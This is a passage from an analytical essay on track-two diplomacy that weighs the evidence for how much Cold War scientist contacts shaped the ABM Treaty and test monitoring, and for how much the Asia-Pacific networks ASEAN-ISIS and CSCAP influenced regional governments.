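Soviet and American participants agree that the argument for banning missile defences came from the American side, so the first step in the usual account is well supported. In 1964 Jack Ruina, an engineer who had directed the Institute for Defense Analyses, argued to Soviet colleagues that both countries should ban them. Jeremy Stone, then a young mathematician, recalled in *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995*, an interview on the site Russian Peace and Democracy, that Doty's group paid him a thousand dollars that year to present his paper on the subject to high-placed Soviet visitors. The case therefore fits Adler's account of persuasion and gives little support to the idea that dialogues invent new policies jointly.

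There is also good evidence that the Soviet scientists were sceptical at first. Evangelista finds that Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy who led its Pugwash delegation, was deeply doubtful in January 1964. Soviet military doctrine then aimed at striking first if an American attack seemed imminent, so an argument about removing the temptation to do so would have been unfamiliar.

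In the usual account, Millionshchikov changed his mind later in 1964, after more private meetings. Two American scientists who met him before and after thought the meetings had made him more sympathetic. Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, also starts the story with the conversations of 1964, and names Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, as the two who later helped persuade their government.

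The record of the December 1967 meeting doesn't fit this very well. Millionshchikov told the Americans that the Soviet side had opposed Ruina's proposal in 1964 and had not even thought it worth analysing. He said that nobody could ban defences without dealing with offensive missiles too, and that Soviet memories of the Second World War were too vivid for the public to accept such a ban. He said he was pleased that the Americans had shifted and were now willing to discuss offence and defence together. Two other Soviet participants, the historian Vladimir Khvostov and the radio engineer Aleksandr Shchukin, also described this as a change on the American side.

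Someone in Millionshchikov's position might well have presented his own change of mind in this way, especially with Soviet officers listening. The Soviet participants had accepted about half of the American argument on the arms race. The agenda that Millionshchikov proposed included ways of reducing missile defences and keeping them "thin". The engineer Anatoly Blagonravov conceded that defences could increase the number of offensive weapons, though he thought the quality of those weapons would improve anyway, and Shchukin agreed. But Shchukin still maintained that defence was perfectly moral at every level of armaments, and Khvostov wanted limits on both offensive and defensive weapons rather than a ban on one.

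The Americans fairly clearly influenced some Soviet scientists, but 1964 looks too early for a conversion. Doty also told the Moscow meeting that the two sides had been unable to keep in close contact for the previous three years, which makes it harder to credit the result to frequent meetings. A later date would fit better with a 1983 letter to the Federation of American Scientists, in which Soviet scientists dated the persuasion to the late 1960s, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. However, they wanted American scientists to oppose President Reagan's new missile-defence plan, so they had a reason to be generous about the Americans' past influence.

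The two governments limited both offence and defence in 1972, but this doesn't show that the Soviet scientists persuaded the Americans to link them. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, told the Moscow meeting that Washington was already willing to discuss both in official talks. The Soviet scientists may have been hearing about a change in American policy that they had done nothing to cause.

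### Reaching the Soviet leaders

The Soviet participants were well connected. Shchukin, for example, was a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the commission that ran the Soviet arms industry. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* also lists observers from the General Staff, the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry and the KGB, who sat in the back row and took no part in the discussion. By present-day definitions, this was closer to track 1.5 than to track two. The American participants included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, who was national security adviser when the two countries concluded the treaty.

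It's harder to establish whether the Soviet scientists used these connections to argue against missile defence. Before the meeting, Doty (1967) told Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, that the plan had reportedly been cleared with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, but that he and his colleagues could not be sure how their channel connected to Soviet decision-makers. An informal CIA comment attached to the National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967) reported that Soviet scientists favoured talks and saw their own military as the main obstacle, because it seemed to have privileged access to Kosygin.

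Millionshchikov said in Moscow that it would be premature to take the Americans' questions to his government, because a leader would examine him like a student and he didn't want to be unable to answer. This suggests that he expected the leadership to hear him but hadn't yet asked them to on this subject, or at least that he preferred the Americans to think so.

For the years that followed, Evangelista has to rely mostly on circumstantial evidence. Pugwash scientists knew members of the small group that decided Soviet arms control policy. When a leading scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defence at a Pugwash conference in 1967, the dispute came to the leaders' attention. Soviet officials later defended limits on missile defence with the same strategic argument the scientists had heard from the Americans. The scientists may have taught it to them, but Soviet negotiators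 might also have used American language simply because they wanted an agreement with the Americans.

All this makes some influence likely, but there is very little direct evidence of a scientist making the case to a leader. In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) credits the American scientists with a "radical change" in the Moscow leadership's position. That claim seems too strong, given how little evidence there is of the leaders' reasoning.

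### Other explanations for the treaty

Soviet leaders could have heard the argument against missile defence from American officials. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Dobrynin over lunch on 16 January 1964 that both countries could renounce a major missile-defence system. Millionshchikov was so sceptical that same month. By December 1967 the United States had already offered official talks. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all the Americans preparing for Moscow thought it would be most useful to get the Soviet government to accept the offer.

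A defender of the scientists could reply that Soviet leaders had good reason to distrust an American official who advised them to leave their cities undefended, and would find the same advice more credible from a Soviet physicist. That is plausible, and the theory that dialogues carry information would predict it, but it doesn't show that the advice was necessary.

Missile defence was also expensive and didn't work very well. Foster estimated that a major system would cost at least $15–20 billion. The defences around Moscow could cope with only six or seven incoming missiles, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). In 1966 a National Security Council staff member wrote that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm them. A government that knew this would lose little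 by promising not to build more such defences. The Soviet leaders also wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington.

Some Soviet opponents of missile defence had never attended a Pugwash meeting. They reached their view by thinking about the technology and reading American publications, though Evangelista describes them as unusually independent-minded. More Soviet scientists might eventually have reached the same view.

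How much the scientists mattered therefore depends largely on what Soviet leaders believed about the technology when they agreed to the treaty. If their technical advisers had all become pessimistic, the leaders would probably have accepted limits anyway. If a good deal of optimism remained, as Evangelista thinks, they gave up something they valued, and the argument that defences were dangerous as well as costly becomes a much better explanation for their decision. Nobody has produced a document that settles this. A cautious reading is that the scientists gave the leaders another reason to do something they were already inclined to do.

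Scientists' influence in Moscow can't explain why the United States signed the ABM Treaty. The documents in the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* suggest that President Nixon's senior officials valued the treaty because it could help check the Soviet missile build-up.

### A monitoring network run by scientists

The clearest achievement of unofficial contact came in the 1980s, when American and Soviet scientists installed instruments in the ground near a nuclear test site. The scientists ran this confidence-building measure themselves, though they needed permission from both governments.

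A 1963 treaty had banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The problem with banning underground tests was how to verify compliance. American opponents of a complete ban claimed that the Soviet Union could make the seismic signal of an underground explosion 300 times weaker by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern, while Soviet officials feared letting in foreign inspectors. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests unilaterally, but Reagan declined to do the same.

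In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, three of the scientists involved, recall that Velikhov, at a conference in Copenhagen, proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, suggested that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov did seek his government's permission, obtained it over a weekend and signed the agreement.

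American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. With Soviet colleagues, they set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site and placed the permanent seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise. They chose instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because small explosions are easier to detect at those frequencies. A Norwegian array had demonstrated this in 1979, when a distant earthquake was the visible signal between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz but a half-kiloton Soviet test stood out clearly between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

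Two years later the Soviet seismologists went to Nevada. The teams set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the rock transmitted seismic waves. This measurement helps analysts estimate the size of a nuclear test from its signal. The project did not verify a ban, since the United States had not agreed to one. But it produced useful data and showed that the Soviet government would accept American instruments and scientists near a nuclear test site.

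The political effects are harder to judge. Von Hippel and colleagues say that this openness had a dramatic impact in the House of Representatives. In August 1986 the House voted to halt tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did too, and a congressional staff member who had attended the Moscow workshop worked on the measure. The timing and the staff member's role make a link plausible. But the Senate did not pass a moratorium for another six years, by which time the Soviet Union had collapsed. President George H. W. Bush signed the moratorium into law in October 1992, with a requirement to negotiate a complete ban. The resulting 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, although every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has complied with it since 1998. The stations may have helped the House measure pass, but the evidence hardly justifies giving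 them much credit for the treaty.

Cochran and Velikhov tried something similar at sea in July 1989. American negotiators had said that nobody could tell a nuclear-armed cruise missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspection. A neutron detector on a Soviet helicopter registered the warhead of a cruise missile aboard the cruiser *Slava* from up to 70 metres away.

A later case offers better evidence that an idea passed from unofficial talks into policy. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Mikhailov liked the idea and soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. From 1993 to 2013, fuel made from 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium met about half the needs of American nuclear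 power stations. Russia badly needed the money, and someone else might have thought of selling uranium. But because we know who had the idea, which official heard it and when, this case requires far less inference than the ABM case. It also helped that Mikhailov attended the workshop himself, as officials do in track 1.5 talks.

### Independence under state control

None of the Soviet participants was independent in the way a privately funded American institute is. In late 1966 Millionshchikov tried to invite the Americans to Moscow but couldn't get clearance. When permission came the following autumn, a Soviet colleague said it had come "from the top". In Pugwash's early years, the Soviet government had hoped to use it for propaganda and tried to dictate what the Soviet delegation did there, with mixed success.

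Yet some of these people had leaders' trust because they gave honest technical advice. Around 1980, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Velikhov took part in a Central Committee review that rejected a plan to put missile interceptors into orbit as too costly and vulnerable. He was also discussing arms control with Americans at the time. After Reagan announced his space-based defence plan in 1983, Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, led studies that recommended cheaper countermeasures instead of copying it.

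The Americans weren't fully independent either. Officials briefed them before the 1967 meeting and suggested what they might say about multiple warheads. Doty told the Soviet side that his group's views on strategic questions were close to the administration's. But Wiesner and Ruina had advised their government against missile defence, and Wiesner had written a magazine article criticising its decision to deploy a system. That gave Soviet listeners reason to think he meant what he said.

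Kraft's autonomy dilemma seems less severe in these cases than it might have been. The scientists belonged to state institutions and needed enough freedom to say that a weapon wouldn't work. Their leaders had a use for such advice because an error would be very expensive. The 1967 meeting gives some reason to doubt that this would carry over to subjects on which experts have less technical authority. The participants spent the whole second day and part of the third on the Vietnam War. Each side asked the other to press its own government, and they did not come close to a common position. The same people, with the same access to power, had a fairly productive discussion of missile defence.

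### How far famous cases can be trusted

People study Pugwash because it is famous, and it is famous partly because governments later signed treaties its members had wanted. This is a serious flaw in the evidence, because a list of famous successes can't show how often unofficial talks have influence. Ten years after the first conference, the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained at the Moscow meeting that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. Historians who cite the ABM Treaty are choosing one of the best results from a long series of meetings.

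As with recent dialogues, many of the accounts come from participants. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran wrote theirs to encourage younger scientists to follow their example, and they are unlikely to have dwelt on meetings that achieved nothing. Archives only partly correct for this. Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than he might have hoped, according to *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, notes of a conversation published by Russian Peace and Democracy. Nearly twenty years after Evangelista's book appeared, Kraft (2018), a historian of Pugwash, still wrote that we know "remarkably little" about the impact of such groups.

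Even with complete archives, historians would have to infer what leaders would have done without the scientists' advice. A memo in which Brezhnev cited Millionshchikov would prove that the argument had reached him, but he might have signed the treaty without it. Historians can make such judgements more reliable by looking at cases in which similar scientists with similar access failed. They could also count how many of a network's proposals governments adopted, provided the organisation kept a list of everything it proposed.

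## The record of a standing network: ASEAN-ISIS and CSCAP

CSCAP, the Asia-Pacific network of research institutes, came close to keeping such a list. Between April 1994 and March 2009 it issued 14 numbered memoranda, mainly for the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF), where the region's governments discuss security. It also recorded when its working groups met and what they discussed. *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Ball and Kwa, 2010) contains much of this record, along with older and more critical studies of the network. One editor, Desmond Ball, who wrote the history, was a CSCAP co-chair from 2000 to 2002, and the other, Kwa Chong Guan, led its Singapore committee. Their praise therefore carries somewhat less weight, but several of the most damaging details come from Ball's own chapters.

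### From ASEAN-ISIS to CSCAP

CSCAP grew out of a smaller network in Southeast Asia. The secretariat of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) was too weak to do much policy research, and think tanks in its member states took on that work. According to *The ASEAN-ISIS Network* (Stone, 2011), they launched the ASEAN Institutes of Strategic and International Studies (ASEAN-ISIS) as a formal association in 1988. The founders were institutes in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, plus one individual, the Filipino scholar Carolina Hernandez, whose institute took her place in 1991.

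ASEAN-ISIS was legally a non-governmental organisation (NGO), but most of its institutes depended on state funding or belonged to the state. Directors of the Malaysian institute often wrote speeches for the prime minister. Stone suggests that some of the institutes were really GONGOs (government-organised NGOs) or MANGOs (government-manipulated NGOs). She adds that governments also fund many Western think tanks, though these work in more open societies.

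In 1991 ASEAN-ISIS began a two-year project on regional security with the Pacific Forum in Honolulu and institutes in Seoul and Tokyo. Scholars and officials from 17 countries took part and concluded that the region needed something more structured than a series of conferences. Institutes from ten countries agreed on a plan in Seoul in November 1992 and founded CSCAP in Kuala Lumpur on 8 June 1993. They modelled it loosely on an unofficial body for economic cooperation, and many of them already ran that body's national committees.

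The founders wanted a non-governmental organisation that included government officials. They thought independence would let members discuss subjects too sensitive for official meetings. They also expected officials, attending in their private capacity, to bring in government money and make governments take the results seriously. In Ball's account, they believed that the chance of an idea being implemented should matter as much as its merits. The design therefore contained, from the start, the autonomy dilemma that Herman Kraft described in 2000.

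### How CSCAP works

Each country or region has a member committee, usually hosted by a research institute that recruits members and raises the money. The number of committees grew from the original ten to 21 by the end of 2001, including committees for China, Russia, North Korea, India and Europe. Together they had 452 individual members in 1995 and about 750 in 2000. Representatives of the committees form a steering committee, which meets about twice a year under two co-chairs, one from an ASEAN country and one from outside ASEAN. The Malaysian institute provides a small secretariat.

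In CSCAP's first decade, five working groups did most of its work. A group would draft a memorandum, the steering committee would debate and approve it, and the co-chairs would send it to the ARF. In June 2002 two groups submitted long analytical reports as draft memoranda. Barry Desker, a Singaporean ambassador who was then a co-chair, pointed out that nobody attaches studies to the policy memoranda that ministers receive. The groups cut one draft to three pages and the other to four.

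CSCAP approves memoranda by consensus but does not require unanimity. A member who objects to part of a text can register a reservation and let the rest go forward, and is not expected to comply with the disputed part. The network used this rule in 1997 to approve guidelines on maritime cooperation, although some members objected to passages on naval cooperation and surveillance. Without the rule, each member committee would have had a veto. However, a government that receives such a text can't assume that the other governments' experts agree with all of it.

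A shortage of money limited what the groups could study. The American committee had no government subsidy and owed $20,000 a year in dues, the highest in the network. In 2000 the steering committee agreed to cut this amount by 10%. Japan and Europe paid similar amounts, but with help from their governments. A committee that proposed a subject also had to pay for the study, which favoured those with contacts in a ministry or a foundation. American participants in working groups paid their own way, so attendance sometimes depended on who could afford the flight.

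In 2004 the steering committee replaced the working groups with study groups that could run for at most two years. The co-chairs had complained that some groups felt obliged to keep meeting after achieving their original objectives, which suggests that continuity is not valuable in itself. One study group, on weapons of mass destruction, found its own funding and kept going, and it had held ten meetings by the end of 2009.

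### What governments accepted and refused

The working group on confidence and security building measures was the busiest of the five, with 22 meetings between October 1994 and May 2004. Its co-chairs came from the United States, South Korea and Singapore. The group first worked on ways for states to be more open about their armed forces. In April 1996 it reviewed existing defence white papers, which are governments' published statements of defence policy, and produced a model outline based on them. States that used the outline would give each other roughly the same kinds of information.

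Governments made some use of this model. Sheldon Simon, an American political scientist, reports in a 2002 evaluation of CSCAP, reprinted by Ball and Kwa, that the ARF's officials' group on confidence building adopted it. He adds that Mongolia and Vietnam used it in their white papers, that China applied parts of it in two of its papers, and that even Taiwan, which doesn't belong to the ARF, drew on it. He relied on interviews with officers of the American committee, whose leader, Ralph Cossa, co-chaired the working group that wrote the model. The claim may well be right, and anyone could test it by comparing the white papers, which are public, with the model.

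The group had less success with a regional arms register. The United Nations already had a register of conventional arms, which most states in the region joined. CSCAP's experts considered a regional version that would have been more detailed and meaningful, but also more intrusive. Governments were unwilling to accept it, and work stalled. According to Simon, China thought the proposal was too close to an intelligence operation.

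The two outcomes probably differed because of who controls the information. A government that follows a model white paper still decides what to put under each heading, and can be vague where it likes. A detailed register would have specified which facts to report about its weapons, so an omission would have been obvious. The register would have done more to reduce uncertainty, which is also why some governments didn't want it.

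The group spent more time on nuclear energy than on any other subject and devoted six meetings solely to it. Asian demand for electricity was growing quickly, and some experts worried that civilian nuclear programmes would make neighbours suspicious, because plutonium from reactor fuel can have military uses. The group studied whether Asia could copy Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, which provides for regional inspections and common ownership of nuclear materials. Members decided that it couldn't, because Asia lacked the political community that made Euratom possible.

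They turned instead to a looser body called PACATOM, which would have begun by collecting and sharing information on safety. Even this seemed premature, particularly after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 reduced government budgets. The group also discussed spent fuel, but no member would recommend disposing of it outside the country that produced it. The group was left with a public website on the region's nuclear programmes, run with help from an American government monitoring centre in New Mexico. It later added information on research and reprocessing facilities to the site.

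The website was a modest transparency measure that the experts could run without government agreement. But Simon found that nuclear power, unlike white papers, had not reached the ARF's agenda. CSCAP also left nuclear weapons out of this work because its members considered them too sensitive. This was a serious omission if unofficial talks are useful mainly because they can deal with subjects that officials must avoid.

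### The definition of preventive diplomacy

CSCAP's best claim to have influenced governments is in preventive diplomacy, meaning diplomatic action to prevent disputes or keep them from becoming armed conflicts. In 1995 the ARF's foreign ministers endorsed a plan to move from confidence building to preventive diplomacy and eventually to conflict resolution, but they had not settled what preventive diplomacy would involve. Some governments could reasonably fear that it would give outsiders an excuse to interfere.

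The working group took up the subject in October 1996 and invited ARF officials to its meeting the following May. A larger conference in September 1997 proposed that the ARF's chair be allowed to offer good offices, that is, to help the parties to a dispute talk to each other. The working group held a workshop in Bangkok from 28 February to 2 March 1999, immediately before a meeting of the ARF's own group on confidence building. Officials from 19 of the ARF's 22 members attended.

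Independent specialists and officials first debated principles and case studies together. A small group of non-governmental specialists then wrote a working definition and a statement of principles. The full workshop reviewed the text, made minor changes and sent it to the officials' meeting, which began the next day. That June, Australia's foreign ministry said the draft would "no doubt form the basis" of the ARF's work on the subject the following year. ARF officials agreed on a version in Kuala Lumpur in April 2001, and the ARF adopted it later that year.

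This is much better evidence of transfer than historians have for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. There is a text, a date and a known route into government, and an official from a participating state described its importance at the time. It also shows why access and repeated meetings mattered. The specialists worked on the subject for more than two years before the workshop, where they presented their draft in person to the officials who would have to use it.

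However, the case supports only a fairly modest claim about track-two influence. The ARF had already chosen preventive diplomacy as its next stage and had asked CSCAP for suggestions. The specialists then drafted a text that officials wanted, which fits Christian Ruhl's idea of a diplomatic subsidy. Officials might well have eventually written something similar without them.

The text was also cautious. It restricted preventive diplomacy to disputes between states, required the consent of the parties, ruled out coercion and forbade interference in a state's internal affairs. Simon thought these principles protected the parties' sovereignty as much as they prevented escalation. Yet the workshop had discussed mediation in Cambodia and the southern Philippines. Both conflicts were within a state, so the adopted principles would not obviously have covered them.

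Adopting a definition of preventive diplomacy did not lead the ARF to practise it. In 2007 a CSCAP study group was still recommending that the ARF clarify its objectives and set benchmarks. The ARF then commissioned the Pacific Forum and a Singaporean institute to report on best practice. In November 2009, more than eight years after governments had agreed on the definition, a Thai official who worked with the ARF asked CSCAP to examine the scope of preventive diplomacy measures. Cossa, who had helped to write the definition, urged the ARF to "put words into action".

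### Fifteen years of gaining access

CSCAP's relations with the ARF improved slowly. Its first memorandum reached ARF officials in April 1994, before the forum's first ministerial meeting, and they gave it only cursory attention. China was also an obstacle because it insisted that any unofficial activity the ARF recognised should include participants from every ARF member, and China did not join CSCAP until December 1996. After China joined, CSCAP could serve the whole forum, but it also had to accommodate Chinese objections.

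In March 1999, at the same series of meetings that produced the preventive diplomacy text, officials declined to give CSCAP a formal link to the ARF but agreed to informal ones. Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, pressed for closer contact when he chaired the forum in 1999–2000. In 2002 CSCAP's co-chairs sent the ARF a six-page statement on the forum's future. It reached Brunei two days before officials met there, and they noted it.

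In Ball's history, CSCAP finally gained access to official meetings in March 2007, when two representatives went to Helsinki to report to the ARF's group on confidence building. Officials let them stay for the whole meeting, "perhaps because of the great distances they had travelled". By 2009 CSCAP's representatives regularly attended that group and had also attended a full meeting of the ARF's senior officials.

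This history supports the view that access takes years to build, but it's less clear that more access led to more influence. CSCAP achieved its best-documented result when it had only informal links. It may also have influenced the vision statement that ARF ministers adopted in July 2009, since the 2007 study group had recommended a "Vision 2020 Statement". But organisations readily produce vision statements without advice, and the sequence alone doesn't establish where the ministers got the idea.

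### What counting meetings can't show

Brian Job, a Canadian political scientist and CSCAP co-chair from 2002 to 2004, tried to measure the growth of regional dialogue by counting official and unofficial multilateral meetings. His count in Ball and Kwa's volume covers 1993 to 2000, and a second chart continues to 2006. Such counts help show that a new kind of diplomacy had become routine. According to Ball, unofficial meetings on Asia-Pacific security were taking place more than once a week by 1993–94, in a region where governments had previously resisted multilateral talks.

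But a count of meetings gives a workshop of 20 specialists the same weight as a conference of 300 people. It doesn't show whether anyone with influence attended, or whether the same few people went to meeting after meeting. If official and unofficial meetings increase together, the count doesn't show which caused the other, since governments that have decided to talk may also pay for more unofficial talks. Job argued that track two had changed how governments understood their interests and helped them accept cooperative security, the idea that states can become safer by working with one another as well as by defending against one another. Testing that argument would require evidence of what governments believed before and after.

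CSCAP's own figures show how misleading a count can be.

| Working group | Meetings | Memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and security building measures | 22 | 1 |
| Maritime cooperation | 14 | 4 |
| Transnational crime | 14 | 2 |
| Comprehensive and cooperative security | 13 | 1 |
| North Pacific | 10 | 0 |

The confidence-building group held the most meetings, and the maritime group produced the most memoranda. But the ARF most appreciated the preventive diplomacy text, which wasn't a memorandum. The North Pacific group produced no memoranda, as its organisers had expected. They aimed to get people talking about Korea, and in early 1997 they brought North Korean and Chinese participants to a meeting in Vancouver. A list of meetings or papers cannot show whether those conversations made anyone less suspicious.

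### The autonomy dilemma in practice

Kraft, a Filipino scholar who belonged to his country's CSCAP committee, thought that track two succeeded in the 1990s largely because of its links with governments. He also thought these links had blurred the line between official and unofficial talks, and so reduced track two's capacity for critical thinking. By the end of the decade, in his view, the most interesting ideas were coming from campaigning and civil society groups, and he suggested that the institutes work more closely with them.

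The membership of CSCAP's committees is good evidence for his concern. The Russian foreign ministry sponsored the Russian committee. The Chinese committee's leaders were two senior diplomats, a general and a high-ranking official of the State Council, China's cabinet. China's foreign ministry vetted everyone the committee sent to working groups. Of the committee's 45 members in 2001, only 15 came from universities or from think tanks outside government agencies, and only one lived outside Beijing.

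Democracies had versions of the same problem. Singapore's committee moved in 1995 from a private institute to a think tank of the defence ministry, which paid its costs. The Canadian committee got most of its money from the government, and about six of its 30 members were serving senior officials. The American committee accepted any specialist in Asian security who paid a modest fee, and had the most trouble paying its bills.

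China's conditions on Taiwanese participants are the clearest example of how one government's position could become a rule for everyone in CSCAP. When CSCAP's members admitted China in December 1996, they agreed on terms for Taiwanese participation, but no one from Taiwan attended a working group for another two years. Guidelines from December 2004 normally limited each study group to two Taiwanese experts and required CSCAP to describe them as coming from "Chinese Taipei" or "Taipei, China". They also applied the "One China" principle to all CSCAP activities. The Taiwan Strait is one of the most likely places for a war between great powers, and these rules restricted who could discuss it and in what terms.

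Because China objected strenuously, the steering committee also avoided taking any position on the Spratly Islands, a group in the South China Sea claimed by China and several Southeast Asian states. The maritime working group discussed the islands anyway. It commissioned papers on the dispute, including one in which Mark Valencia, an American specialist, set out ways for the claimants to manage the area jointly. Participants identified practical obstacles, such as armed forces being reluctant to share marine data that might compromise naval deployments.

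This suggests that independence varied within the network. A working group could discuss one scholar's paper because it committed nobody else, but a statement from the steering committee would have carried every member's name, including China's. CSCAP's annual security outlook used a similar distinction. At the Chinese committee's suggestion, each edition carries a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect members' views. The notice was presumably meant to protect the committees, but it may also have let the writers write more freely. In the 2009–10 edition, Job and Erin Williams wrote that the region's institutions were increasingly failing to respond to its security crises, a blunter judgment than the full membership would probably have approved.

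National positions could prevent members from agreeing on a common text. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, CSCAP tried to write a memorandum on counter-terrorism for the ARF. The steering committee dropped it in 2004 after several drafts because agreement seemed unlikely. Ball attributes the failure to committees that "remain beholden to their Track 1 positions". A later group produced a memorandum on the causes of terrorism.

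### The case for staying close to officials

Defenders of the network can point out that its most successful text depended on the links to government that worried Kraft. If officials had stayed away from the Bangkok workshop, the specialists might have written a bolder definition, and the ARF might have ignored it. Stone similarly argues that ASEAN-ISIS's formal and informal ties to governments made it a very effective means of influence. From 1993 its institutes consulted ASEAN's foreign ministries annually. According to Simon, none of CSCAP's national committees had such regular access, except perhaps those in communist states.

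Close ties to governments also didn't prevent CSCAP from getting ahead of them on some subjects. In May 1998 its crime group warned that crime in cyberspace was a significant threat to national and regional security. Singapore's committee had been reluctant to help lead work on crime, because the foreign and defence ministries couldn't see what crime had to do with Singapore's security. The group went ahead under Australian, Philippine and Thai co-chairs. In a network of 21 committees, an idea that one government dislikes may find a sponsor elsewhere, at least when it doesn't touch on territory or sovereignty.

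The defence persuasively explains why governments adopted CSCAP's proposals. It is less persuasive as a reply to Kraft, who had already granted that official links brought influence. He objected that the institutes limited what they thought about in order to keep that influence. CSCAP's record suggests that these limits did the most harm on the subjects most likely to cause a war, including nuclear weapons, Taiwan and the islands of the South China Sea. On safer subjects, the influence was probably worth the limits.

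Participants close to their governments were also useful for ruling out proposals. A Chinese diplomat in a working group could tell the others fairly reliably that Beijing would never accept an arms register, and so save them from wasting time on one, even if they learned little from his reassurances about China's intentions.

### Simon's mixed verdict

Simon carried out the most systematic outside evaluation of CSCAP in its first decade. In 2000 and 2001 he interviewed members of 11 committees in Asia and North America, including those of the United States, China, South Korea and the main ASEAN states. He also spoke to ARF officials in six countries and to ASEAN's secretary-general, and attended a steering committee meeting in Kuala Lumpur. He asked whether CSCAP had produced new thinking, drawn on a range of experts, represented opposing views and affected the ARF.

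He sensibly interviewed the supposed audience as well as the authors, which many studies of track two don't do. But most of his interviewees had a stake in the network. He questioned ARF officials in six countries, but China wasn't one of them, and a member of the Chinese committee conducted the interviews in Beijing for him. His study is therefore better evidence of how CSCAP worked than of whether it affected Chinese policy.

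He called CSCAP a "fine exemplar" of track two and credited it with the definition of preventive diplomacy, a database on nuclear safety practices and several proposals on managing the oceans that the ARF had taken up. But he found that specialists tended to limit their ideas to what they thought governments would accept, and that "national differences frequently trump scholarly objectivity". A South Korean member told him that fewer than ten of the more than 60 members of his country's committee were in control, and that the community of experts there had "become static".

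Simon concluded that CSCAP was an epistemic community that played a significant role in official deliberations. It does seem to have played that role in preventive diplomacy, but whether it was an epistemic community is doubtful. Simon used a shortened version of Peter Haas's definition that omits shared beliefs about causes and shared standards of evidence. He also reported that CSCAP's participants had more differences than similarities, beyond a commitment to dialogue and to settling disputes peacefully. The network looks more like a place where experts loyal to different governments could write careful texts together.

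Simon also suggested that the meetings may have mattered more for allaying suspicions than for the recommendations they produced. But his interviews weren't designed to measure changes in suspicion, and military spending gives little reason to think it eased. Sam Bateman, the Australian co-chair of the maritime group, noted in 2001 that navies in the region were buying more weapons and explaining this more openly as a response to threats from one another. He concluded that the group's early optimism had not been justified. Still, few people would expect a working group to stop a naval build-up, and spending might have risen faster without the group.

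### Calls for reinvention

By 2025 some of CSCAP's own leaders thought it had to change. Kwa wrote that the cooperative order CSCAP had helped to build was crumbling and that the network needed to reinvent itself. His commentary, *ASEAN Think Tanks* (2025), was published by RSIS, the Singaporean school that hosts CSCAP's local committee. He blamed financial crises, terrorism, populism and the pandemic for turning governments back towards narrow national interests. He thought experts could no longer assume they understood a problem well enough to recommend a solution, and should first compare how each country saw it. He added that CSCAP would not manage crises itself but might help its members communicate during them.

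The diagnosis is plausible, and it comes from an insider who has co-chaired the Singapore committee since 1993. But Kwa had also argued in the 2010 volume that CSCAP should become a "learning" community, and other contributors had warned then that newer and better-funded institutions might push it aside. He was still making the case 15 years later, which suggests that a standing network can survive long without solving its problems. His proposal would also make some of CSCAP's influence less visible, because a shared understanding is harder to trace into government than a two-page definition.

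In RSIS's *Revitalising ASEAN Diplomacy* (2025), Kwa and his colleague Gordon Kang made more practical recommendations. They wanted governments to reinforce CSCAP and ASEAN-ISIS, plan for the medium and long term, and concentrate on less political subjects such as disaster relief and climate resilience. This would probably keep members participating, but it would also repeat the trade-off CSCAP made in the 1990s. For Myanmar, they made the bolder proposal that unofficial talks include opposition groups with no seat in ASEAN's official meetings, where the military rulers represent the country.

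Kang and Kwa also saw an opening with North Korea, which is still a member of CSCAP and can send experts if its government chooses to. However, they reported that almost all unofficial regional contact with the country had been stagnant since the pandemic.

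## Interviews, statistics and experiments

Simon's interviews covered one network. To find out whether unofficial talks usually change anything, a researcher has to compare several dialogues, or compare people who attended with people who didn't. Some researchers have interviewed participants and officials, and at least one has done a statistical study of mediators. Psychologists and economists have run experiments in which who meets whom is decided at random. These experiments are the most rigorous studies, but most of them measure prejudice among young people rather than decisions in defence ministries.

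### What participants and officials told interviewers

Kaye (2007), in *Talking to the Enemy*, compared regional dialogues on arms control and security in the Middle East and South Asia. According to RAND's summary of the study, about 100 track-two events on the Middle East took place during the 1990s. About 750 people took part, an estimated 200 of them from the military.

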